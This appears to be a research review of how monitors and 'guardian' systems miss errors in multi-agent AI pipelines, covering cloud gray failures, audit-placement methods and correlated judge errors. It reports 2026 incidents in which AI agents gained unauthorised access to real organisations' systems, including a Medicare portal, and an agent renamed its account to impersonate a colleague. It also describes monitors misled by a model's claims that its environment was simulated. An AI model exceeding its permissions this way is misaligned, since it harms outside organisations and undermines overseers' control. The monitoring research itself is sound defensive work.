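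| 3 | The agent retrieves the same number but leaves it out of the summary | Approved | Wrong |

After run 2, an employee pays the invoice by hand and the guardian's log records a success. Nobody corrects the account number saved in memory, so run 3 sends money to the wrong account again. To stop this, someone has to correct the saved number and anything agents derived from it, such as a payment template.

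Chen and colleagues stress that information can be legitimate when an agent saves it and become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely. For example, an agent might correctly note that a manager allowed one urgent payment without a purchase order, and later treat this as a general rule.

Reid and colleagues describe a false belief that outlasted repeated correction. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days looking for the list, even though people kept telling them it did not exist.

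This is a single incident with 2025 models, so it can't show how often such errors happen. But it shows why a guardian that reads only messages may not be enough. An empty file kept the false belief going, and any agent that opened the folder could adopt the belief without receiving a message about it. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, would have given the agents a reason to doubt it.

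### Longer runs

Most of the runs in these experiments were short, but persistent errors matter most over much longer periods. Barrak's runs had three stages, and the two main groups of runs that Wang and colleagues studied had median lengths of 33 and 9 steps.

Wang and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson, an agent manages a simulated vending business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Every model tested had runs that went off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. The decisions were simple, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of the business over a long time. In the other study, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much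 later.

In one run from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, an agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the name back.

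These studies followed the agents' performance but didn't track a guardian's miss rate over time, and neither did the experiments with planners, damaged messages or shared errors. Helm and colleagues came closest. Their moving-baseline monitor largely missed a slow change, but this result doesn't show whether a guardian misses more ordinary errors in its sixth month than in its first.

Research on repair has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again or whether it reaches everything derived from the faulty item.

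### What the accumulation model still lacks

Researchers have measured how often errors arise, which is one of the quantities in the model of stored errors, but they measured it per question or per task rather than per day. A planner in Barrak's study was wrong between 0.8% and 40% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark used. To get a daily figure, a company would have to measure the error rate on its own work and multiply it by the number of questions or tasks it handles each day.

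Nearly all estimates of how often errors are repaired come from within a single run or conversation. Barrak's later agents corrected about 27% of wrong answers per stage and made about 1% of right answers wrong. If further critics kept up those rates, the share of wrong answers would level off at about 4%. It would probably stay higher in practice, because the questions that are still wrong after two reviews tend to be the hard ones. Xiao and colleagues found that about a fifth of errors were corrected per turn in memory that the system kept rewriting. For repair over months, the best evidence is still the study of AI-written code by Liu and colleagues.

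No experiment here measures how many new errors an old one produces. The AI Village case suggests that an error can produce others, since one invented list led to a misleading file and days of wasted work. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused faulty information in 74 of their 95 failed runs, but reusing an error doesn't necessarily create a new one, and the rate might differ in successful runs.

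Agents recovered from errors most clearly when they saw the facts again. In one set of website tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped a message containing a table that the agents needed. The agents later received another table in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

A fresh look at the evidence has to come from a source that the fault hasn't reached. Zhou and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checked the evidence and fetched it again if it found a problem. In the chain, the safeguard rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none of 18 when the fault also affected the new deliveries.

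Rechecking the misread account number would mean going back to the supplier's own details. Agents save such details to avoid looking them up every time, which makes the pipeline faster but removes the step most likely to expose the error.

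## Evidence from deployed systems and incidents

Experiments can measure what a monitor misses, but they can't show how long a real blind spot lasts or who eventually finds it. The longest experience with such blind spots comes from cloud computing, where companies have used automatic monitors since well before AI agents existed.

### Gray failure in cloud computing

Cloud providers run so many machines that some are always broken. They rely on failure detectors, programs that check whether each component is working so that other programs can restart or replace it. Failure detectors commonly wait for heartbeats, short messages that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running.

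A component can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing its job. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe several such cases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Gray Failure*. They say a gray failure occurs when at least one user of a system (a person or another program) observes a fault while the system's own detector observes none.

| | Users see no problem | A user sees a problem |
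| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector reports no problem | The system works, or has a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| Detector reports a problem | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, which the system starts to repair |

In one case, a fault such as a driver bug cut virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software) off from the network. The program monitoring them received their heartbeats by a local route that didn't use the network, so it kept recording them as healthy. Repairs began only when a customer complained. One such machine's log showed failures only when the user restarted it to try to fix the problem. The program couldn't have detected the fault from the heartbeats, because they were the same with and without it.

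Another case shows how a missed fault can create new ones. A storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that decides where to store data. That program kept sending data until the server crashed and restarted, then treated the server as healthy and sent more. A detector eventually took the server out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers and caused more of them to fail in the same way. In the model of stored errors, g is the number of new errors that each old one produces, although Huang and colleagues don't estimate it for this case. The programs that used the storage had started to record more errors before the storage system detected a problem, so someone who combined the two records would have had time to prevent the collapse.

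Redundant parts can make gray failures worse. Networks have extra switches so that traffic can go around one that stops, but traffic doesn't go around a switch that loses only some of the data. If a request contacts m servers through n central switches, the chance that it crosses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With four switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7%, so one bad switch slows nearly every request. Each additional switch could also fail in this way.

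Crashes were also hard to diagnose. A virtual machine's disk is stored elsewhere in the data centre, so a storage or network fault could crash the machine and look like a fault in the machine itself. Without clear evidence, teams blamed each other. Azure later deployed the system described in *Deepview*, which combines data on disk failures from many machines with a map of the components those machines depend on. The system reduced the number of unexplained disk failures from tens of thousands to several hundred, and the time to detect an incident to under 10 minutes.

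Huang and colleagues (2017) say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience and give no count. The problem has lasted, since Li and Huang were still presenting cases from Azure in their 2024 conference talk, *Gray Failure*. The 2017 paper also separates failures that no single component could have detected from failures that a better detector would have caught, which is close to the distinction between structural blind spots and judgement errors.

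Gray failures are among the less serious blind spots because, by definition, someone notices them. If neither the detector nor any user sees a problem, Huang and colleagues count this as no failure, or at most a minor hidden one. That makes sense for a cloud service, whose customers soon notice missing data, but not for the invoice pipeline. When the company pays from last year's purchase order, it loses $600 even though the guardian and the supplier both see a normal payment.

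### Panorama: evidence from the users of a service

If users notice faults that the detector misses, one remedy is to collect what the users see. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes Panorama, a system that does this automatically. When one program gets an error from another, it usually handles the error itself, perhaps by retrying or using an old copy of the data, and doesn't report it to any monitor. Panorama's analysis tool finds the places in the source code where one component calls another and adds a few lines that report the result. Each report records the observer, the component observed and what the observer was doing at the time. Panorama then decides by majority rule whether the component has failed, so one faulty observer can't determine the outcome.

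The researchers reproduced 15 gray failures that had caused severe disruption in four widely used data systems. Panorama detected all 15 within 7 seconds. The existing detectors they tested caught only one of the failures within 300 seconds. They detected it after 86 seconds, when the partial fault had already become a complete failure.

Panorama slowed the systems down by less than 3% and raised few false alarms. During 25 hours of normal operation it produced 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were negative, all in the first 22 seconds while the system was starting up. But it wrongly reported a healthy component as unhealthy when many of the observers were overloaded at once.

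An early version of Panorama missed a failure in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, because of where its reports came from. Corrupted data had stopped the thread that processes requests, but another thread could still add requests to the queue. Panorama recorded each handover as evidence that the stopped thread was healthy. Huang and colleagues solved this by marking such a handover as "pending" until there is evidence that the work is complete, and treating too many pending requests as a sign of failure. The invoice guardian could make the same mistake if the payment tool replies "accepted" as soon as a payment joins a queue.

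A similar system for AI agents probably could not match Panorama's results. All 15 failures were already known, and a broken component tends to cause errors or delays in the programs that use it. But an agent that receives the wrong purchase order gets a complete, readable document and has no error to report. Panorama's approach seems better suited to detecting lost messages and stalled tools than plausible but wrong content.

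### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it runs exercises in a simulated network to test how well the model can attack computer systems. At least four times in 2026, a Claude model being tested this way gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of these cases. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, adds the fourth.

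The original fault was in the test environments, which came from an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. A guardian that read only the instructions could not have detected the open connection, because the instructions were the same whether it was open or closed.

The full transcripts contained evidence of the problem, including signs that the model had reached the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The original miss therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the evidence existed but no guardian was in place to judge it as it arrived.

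On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later. The company searched 141,006 runs and by the following day had found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months before.

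Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, an outside website's automatic security checks removed a harmful file within an hour of the model posting it, but Anthropic and Irregular did not learn of the run until July.

The first search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident among them. It had happened in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic attributes the omission to its use of an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. It isn't clear whether the agent had access to the missing set, so the omission could have been either a judgement error or a structural blind spot.

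Anthropic then tested whether monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. One was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event. Another was the classifier behind "auto mode" in its coding tool, which checks each action before the agent carries it out.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
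| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| An internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

The monitor made a clear judgement error with Mythos 5. It classified the model's actions as harmless because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When given less text, the same monitor flagged about 50 times as many actions. An agent's reasoning had a similar but smaller effect on Ghafouri's clinical judges.

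The internal research model's incident looks more like a structural blind spot. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone. A monitor might also need to know who owned the target. However, the auto-mode classifier had instructions to allow the normal activities of such exercises, and this run looked unusually like a normal one. The low figure could therefore be partly due to the instructions rather than missing information.

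Anthropic also tested its new monitors that block actions as they happen, and reports that they catch this behaviour reliably. But it built them after it knew about the incidents, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle a different kind of failure.

People reading the transcripts were misled in a similar way to the offline monitor. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, after finding that Mythos 5 usually continued even when researchers edited the transcript to make the environment look more real. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on what the model had said about its own beliefs.

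A monitor could read the network traffic correctly and still misjudge it without knowing what access the testers intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates the company's own incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. An internet connection indicated a fault in Anthropic's tests but was a normal part of the institute's.

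### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

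Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | At least 29 days |
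| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |

Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. During the second, OpenAI already knew about the incident but had not told anyone affected. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. The email then went to an inbox for public tip-offs that the agency checked once a day.

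The incident involved two faults, a weakness in the portal and an agent that exceeded its permissions. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident, so its stored records must have contained enough evidence for someone who knew what to look for. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a monitor read the same records in June and passed them, which would be a judgement error, or whether no monitor was reading them, in which case no judgement was made.

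The agency's side is even less clear. Its security centre operates around the clock, yet it began investigating only after OpenAI's email. The portal serves statistics to the public, so visits from strangers are normal, and the agent's requests may have looked much like anyone else's. But they may also have left obvious traces that nobody examined. Telling which happened would require the agency's logs from that night.

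### What companies can report about themselves

The surveys that Gartner and Orchid cite don't show how well organisations can track their agents. They count organisations that use agents, and an organisation can use agents without being able to list them or trace what they did. Asking organisations directly would still have a basic weakness, because respondents can report only on the agents and connections they know about.

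Suppose a company knows of 40 agents and keeps full records for all of them, so it reports 100% coverage. If employees have set up another 20 agents without telling anyone, the true figure is 67%. If the company then discovered those 20, its reported coverage would fall even though it knew more about its agents.

Anthropic's case shows that technical expertise doesn't remove this problem. If Anthropic had been asked in a June 2026 survey whether the models in these tests could reach the internet, it would have sincerely answered no. The company had told the models the same thing in their instructions.

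An organisation that says it can't list its agents is probably right, but reassuring answers need checking against network logs, payment records or another source independent of the respondent's own list. The survey's sponsor also matters, because a company that sells tools for finding agents benefits when many organisations say they can't find theirs.

### Which incidents become known

People can report only the errors they notice, so a collection of incidents can't show how many went unseen. The invoice company might hear about five double payments in a year because suppliers return the extra money. Those five reports are equally consistent with about 10 double payments, if half of all suppliers return the money, and about 250, if one in 50 does.

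The known cases can also misrepresent how common each type of error is. Suppose the pipeline makes 100 wrong payments, half too low and half too high. If 90% of underpaid suppliers complain and 5% of overpaid suppliers report the error, the company hears about 45 underpayments and two or three overpayments. It would wrongly conclude that about 95% of its errors are underpayments, and might then adjust the guardian to look mainly for those.

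The AI incidents of 2026 have a similar bias. No live monitor at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have raised the alarm in any of the cases above. All of them came to light in reviews that followed the Hugging Face incident, so the five discoveries were not independent. The disclosures clustered between July and September because that was when the companies searched, although the incidents had happened over several months, starting in January.

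Anthropic's reviews are better evidence than a list of news reports because they covered a defined set of runs, but they don't give a rate of unseen errors. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of those runs may have had no open connection, which would make the rate among exposed runs higher. The reviewers could also count only the incidents they recognised.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four is a small sample, and a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The researchers also knew about those four when they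 designed the search, and Claude may be misled by the same reasoning that misled the offline monitor.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases two searches both missed. Suppose supplier complaints reveal 20 wrong payments and a check of bank records reveals 30, with 12 payments on both lists. The bank check found 12 of the 20 cases from complaints, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all wrong payments, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 38, so both searches missed the other 12.

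This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed than any other error. Two searches of the same transcripts usually aren't independent. If both compare each payment with the purchase order that the pipeline retrieved, neither will find a payment based on last year's price. The estimate of unseen errors could then be zero, however many such payments the company has made.

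## Experiments on where to place checks

In several of the 2026 incidents, the evidence was in stored records for weeks or months before anyone recognised it. A guardian built on a language model takes a lot of computing time to read all records as they arrive, so a company has to decide when its guardian should check them.

If the guardian checks only at the end, it reads the run once, but by then the record is long, and an early error may force the agents to redo nearly everything. If it checks every step, it can catch errors sooner and see roughly where they began, but it spends most of its effort on correct work. A company can also have the guardian check only a few steps, but then it has to choose which ones.

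### Choosing audit points under a budget

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing audit points, the outputs that a guardian inspects while the system is running. The agents work in rounds, and the method plans each round's audits based on what has happened so far.

1. The system records every message, tool result and intermediate answer as a point in a dependency graph, with an arrow from each output to the outputs that used it.
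2. It gives each output a weight, which is the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of outputs it can affect (counting itself).
3. For each output, it adds up the weights of that output and of everything upstream that reaches it without passing through an audit point. The sum of these figures over all outputs is the total unchecked exposure.
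4. It picks the audit point that would reduce the total most, recalculates, and picks the next one until the budget runs out. This is a greedy method, because it takes the best single step each time and doesn't compare every combination.
5. At each audit point, the guardian reads all the work since the previous audit points. If the work looks sound, later agents treat the output as trusted. If it doesn't, the system discards only that stretch of work, and the agents redo it.

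Consider a chain of four stages in which every output has a weight of 1. With no audit, each stage carries its own weight plus that of every earlier stage, so the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

| Audit after | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Total exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Stage 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
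| Stage 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Stage 4 (end only) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

With equal weights, the best single audit comes after stage 2, where it removes the weight of two earlier stages from two later ones. The method's own weights are unequal because an early output can affect more than a late one. If every agent has gone equally long without an audit, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The total is then 30 without an audit, 18 with an audit after stage 1, 16 after stage 2 and 21 after stage 3, so stage 2 is still best. But if the first agent has gone three rounds without an audit and the others only one, its weight rises to 12 and stage 1 becomes the best choice.

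Auditing only the last stage scores no better than no audit, but only because of how Wang and colleagues define exposure. An audit reduces total exposure by preventing later outputs from being based on unchecked work, and the last stage has no later outputs. A check at the end can still stop a bad result from leaving the system, and their method always audits the final answer.

The weights also leave out how likely each agent is to make a mistake and whether the guardian could recognise a mistake at that point. In the invoice pipeline, the method would probably favour a check soon after retrieval, since every later stage depends on the purchase order. A guardian there would read last year's order at $120 a pump, find nothing wrong and mark the output as trusted. Later audits would start from that point without checking earlier stages, so a mistaken approval could make the error harder to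 find.

### What the audits achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the method on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which agents that can talk only to their neighbours have to coordinate, for example by agreeing on a leader. They instructed a fifth of the agents to spread false claims and corrupted results.

| Setting | Score | Tokens used (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.82 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no guardian | 0.44 | 39.5 |
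| Attack, AuditAgent | 0.71 | 48.4 |
| Attack, TrinityGuard | 0.76 | 55.0 |
| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.82 | 54.5 |
| Attack, PeerGuard | 0.84 | 65.8 |
| Attack, Multi-Agent Debate | 0.87 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to its level without an attack. It used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, in which agents inspect one another as they interact, but about twice as many as the system used with no attack and no guardian. PeerGuard and Multi-Agent Debate, in which agents argue over their answers, scored higher than the system had without an attack. Presumably they also corrected some of the agents' ordinary mistakes, so a guardian can do more than undo the effect of an attack.

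None of the methods in this comparison checks only the end, so the experiments don't test the claim in Wang and colleagues' introduction that end-only auditing works less well.

Wang and colleagues tested the choice of audit points directly. They varied the share of outputs they audited on two other sets of tasks: logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard and a research exercise in which agents develop ideas together. When they audited 40% of outputs, they also tried choosing those outputs at random.

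| Share of outputs audited | Logic score | Logic tokens (thousands) | Research score | Research tokens (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.393 | 6.8 | 0.377 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 6.9 | 0.757 | 33.2 |
| 40%, random | 0.820 | 8.0 | 0.821 | 37.4 |
| 40%, chosen by the method | 0.860 | 8.2 | 0.902 | 38.5 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9.6 | 0.906 | 42.9 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11.3 | 0.897 | 46.8 |

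Most of the benefit came from having audits at all. Randomly auditing 40% of outputs raised the logic score by 43 points, and choosing the audit points well added another 4, or six questions out of 150. On the research exercise, random audits added 44 points and good placement another 8. Good placement is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work. On the research exercise, auditing a well-chosen 40% of outputs scored about as high as auditing all of them, and auditing everything roughly tripled the false alarms on clean runs.

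More frequent audits also reduced rework, which offset part of the increase in tokens used for auditing. On the logic problems, the tokens that agents used to redo work fell from 2,840 to 940 as the audited share rose from 20% to 100%, because the guardian caught errors before much depended on them. Over the same range, audit tokens rose from 740 to 5,570.

Removing the time since the last audit from the weight lowered the AgentsNet score from 0.82 to 0.76, while removing downstream reach lowered it to 0.79. Time may have mattered more because the same agents misbehaved in every round, so a guardian that visited each agent regularly was bound to reach the bad ones. Regular visits could miss an error that occurs only once, such as a misread digit, if it happens between visits.

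A guardian could also often recognise the false claims from the messages and the task. The results show how to allocate a limited number of checks when checking can catch the errors.

### Sensor placement borrowed from factories

Manufacturers have a similar problem. If one machine drills a hole slightly off-centre, the part may not fit at a much later station, and a sensor at every station would cost too much. Engineers developed a method called Stream of Variation to model how such deviations travel and decide where to measure them. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to teams of AI agents.

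They divide a run into stages and describe each with two equations:

x(k) = F(k)x(k−1) + H(k)z(k) + B(k)u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C(k)x(k) + v(k)

The first equation, the state equation, gives the state x(k), a list of numbers that describes the condition of the work after stage k. It depends on the previous state, on any fault z(k) that enters at that stage, on the information u(k) given to the stage, and on random variation w(k). In the second, the observation equation, y(k) is what a monitor can measure and v(k) is measurement noise. The matrices F, B, H and C set the strength of each effect. Zhang and colleagues fit the model to sound runs, predict what each stage of a new run should look like, and examine the differences.

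A fault at stage k leaves a pattern in the measurements at a later stage l, which they call its signature:

G(l,k) = C(l)F(l)···F(k+1)H(k).

In Zhang and colleagues' example, agents look for the two capitals in Southeast Asia that are furthest apart, and the web-browsing agent returns the wrong pair. The state has three parts, and a retrieval fault of size 1 enters as 1 in the retrieval part, 0.3 in reasoning and 0.2 in verification. With their illustrative values for F, these become 0.9, 0.45 and 0.32 one stage later. A fault that starts in the reasoning stage leaves the retrieval part unchanged, so the two faults have different signatures even if they lead to the same wrong answer.

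To choose where to measure, the method selects the set of at most b stages that maximises

log det(Σ I(l) + ηI),

where I(l) is the information that stage l provides about the possible faults, the plain I is the identity matrix, and η is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined. The determinant, det, is large when the chosen measurements tell the faults apart and close to zero when they repeat one another.

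The pump order shows why this works. Suppose a retrieval error and a calculation error can each change the amount due. The approval summary and the payment request both show the sum of the two errors, so each has the signature (1, 1). The retrieved price, multiplied by 40, shows only the retrieval error, so its signature is (1, 0). If all three measurements are equally noisy, the summary and the payment request give a determinant of 0, while the summary and the retrieved price give a determinant of 1. The rule therefore selects the retrieved price as the second measurement.

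### How much of a run a monitor needs for diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on runs that had already failed, so their results cover diagnosing failures but not detecting them. On Magentic-One, in which a coordinator directs several specialist agents, measuring 10% of the stages located the faulty stage as accurately as measuring all of them. On BFCL, a set of tool-calling tasks, measuring more stages improved accuracy.

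The 10% result is weaker than it sounds because, even with all stages measured, the method named the exact stage in only 39.3% of the Magentic-One failures and 37.5% of those on BFCL. That still beats random guessing (13.6% and 11.7%) and the best of three ways of asking GPT-5.5 (31.5% and 16.5%). There were only 54 Magentic-One failures, so a few runs either way could create or hide a difference between placements. The score for random guessing also suggests that many runs had fewer than ten stages, so measuring 10% of them may often have meant measuring just one.

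On a third dataset, AEGIS, hiding the outputs of two of the five agents made the diagnosis more accurate, apparently because those outputs obscured signs of the real faults. Hiding a different agent's outputs made it much less accurate, as did hiding the web-browsing agent's outputs on Magentic-One. A company would have to experiment to find out which of its agents are informative.

Distance mattered too. On Magentic-One, information given to the stage just before a failure had an average influence of 0.40 on the failed stage in the fitted model, compared with 0.13 for information given four stages before it. The pattern was less regular on BFCL. If faults fade in the same way, a check far downstream has little left to detect.

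The model's biggest weakness for the invoice pipeline is that its measurements can miss a wrong document or amount. On BFCL, it used four figures per stage: the share of argument names that appeared only once in the run, whether the agent made no tool call, the number of failed calls, and the number of errors still unresolved. A successful search that returns last year's purchase order could leave all four unchanged. On Magentic-One, it used a numerical summary of the text, which would probably be much the same for $120 and $105.

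### One review before the reply

A company that wants a simple arrangement can rely on a single late check, a design that *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) describes. The system records the user's request, the tool calls and their results while the agent works. When the agent has drafted its final reply, a small guardian model reads the whole record and either releases or blocks the reply.

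The laboratory placed the check just before the reply partly for practical reasons. A task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and a check after each one would slow the agent down. Most agent frameworks also let developers intervene just before the reply, but the other points where they can intervene vary by framework.

| Test | Unsafe replies, no guardian | Unsafe replies, 4-billion-parameter guardian |
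| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful financial operations | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| Attacks on personal agents | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The guardian helped in all three tests, although it let through about two-thirds of the leaks. Two other guardian models didn't stop any of the leaks. The comparison measured unsafe replies and delay, but not how many acceptable replies the guardian blocked.

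The headline delay, under half a second on average, covers only the time before the guardian began to write. It wrote an analysis before its verdict, so at the reported speeds and lengths, the larger model took about 8 to 11 seconds to finish. This is still modest for a check that happens once per task.

*AgentDoG 1.5* restricts these tests to harm that the final reply would cause. It kept only 35 cases from the third benchmark because many of the original attacks caused harm earlier, through actions outside the conversation. For example, if the invoice agent pays before it reports back, even an accurate review of its report comes too late to prevent the payment.

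Moving the same guardian to an earlier point may not fix this. According to *StepGuard* (2026), an earlier AgentDoG model judged whole runs better than the general model it was built from, but judged single steps worse. The *StepGuard* model, trained for single steps, reached about 83% accuracy on whole runs and 85% on steps. A company therefore needs to test a guardian in the position where it will use it.

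### Fixed rules between stages

Some checks take little enough compute to run after every stage. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which agents write code to process tables of data, and a monitor applies fixed rules to each result. The monitor warns if a stage removes at least 30% of the rows, makes the table more than five times as long, or raises the share of empty cells by 20 percentage points. These checks use no language model and took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task.

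In one task, the agents had to combine three files of hourly magnetic measurements and calculate an average. The files had no column headings, so the code treated the first row of data as headings and matched the rows wrongly. The resulting table was valid but had 260 times too many rows. The code didn't crash, and the column names looked plausible. The row rule caught the problem while the code was still running on a sample of 100 rows, and the agents corrected it.

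This is one case, and Khurana didn't measure how the system performs without the monitor. The rules also miss errors that don't change the shape of the data. For example, a rule that counts empty cells doesn't flag a placeholder such as 9999.99, which means "no measurement". In a later review of 105 tasks, Khurana found 18 failures in which such placeholders had gone into the calculations as real numbers.

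When Khurana switched off an additional review, in which a language model criticises the plan, the share of simple database questions answered correctly rose from 61% to 68%. The review had flagged unlikely problems, and the rewrites to deal with them introduced new errors. Khurana expects such reviews to help on more complex tasks, but this experiment didn't test that.

For invoices, a useful rule would compare the date of the retrieved purchase order with the date of the latest one in the company's register. It would take a few lines of code and catch the $600 overpayment every time, if the register is complete and the rule can read it.

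### Monitors that state what they can see and control

Workflows with several agents often spread the evidence for one decision over several places. Ferrando built a monitoring system that labels each boundary in a workflow by what a monitor can do there. At some boundaries, such as a wrapped tool call, the system holds the operation until the monitor decides. At others, such as the choice of the next step inside the workflow, it can only record what happened.

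Ferrando tested it with eight requests to send an incident report. Six broke a rule and two were legitimate. Approval took place in the local workflow, and the report went out through a separate tool server.

| What the approval monitor received | Bad reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events from both places, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident labels | 1 | 0 |
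| Events from the tool server only | 0 | 2 |

At the tool server, the monitor could stop a report but couldn't see any approvals, so it blocked everything. The best position for stopping an action may therefore be a poor one for judging it, and a guardian there may need information from elsewhere. The eight requests were constructed to show this problem and don't measure how often it happens.

An agent can also miss evidence because it arrives too late. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, considers a team of agents that reviews software changes. One agent runs tests, another looks for security problems, and a third decides whether to merge the change. The tests pass, and the third agent receives that result. A later test then fails, but the third agent decides before the new result arrives. It approves the merge, correctly applying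 the rule to everything it has received.

Bollig's system lets a developer write rules about this kind of knowledge, such as "the latest test result to reach this agent is a pass, and it concerns the same version of the change". Each agent keeps a record of the latest events it could know about from every other agent, and Bollig gives a computer-checked proof that the monitor evaluates such rules correctly. The rules still cover only what the agent could know. An observer with a complete log of messages in the order they were sent would have seen the failure, but the agent would have to wait for that log or ask the tester again before deciding. For a payment, a short wait may well be worthwhile.

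### Whether extra guardians fail independently

A company could add guardians instead of moving the one it has. If two guardians each miss 10% of the errors visible to them, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of those errors. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Related models agreed more often, but one pair from different companies with no known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, which suggests that better guardians won't automatically be more independent.

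A guardian usually answers yes or no, so two guardians that are wrong on the same case must give the same answer. The important measure is how often they are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

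The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. For nine judges the result is 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

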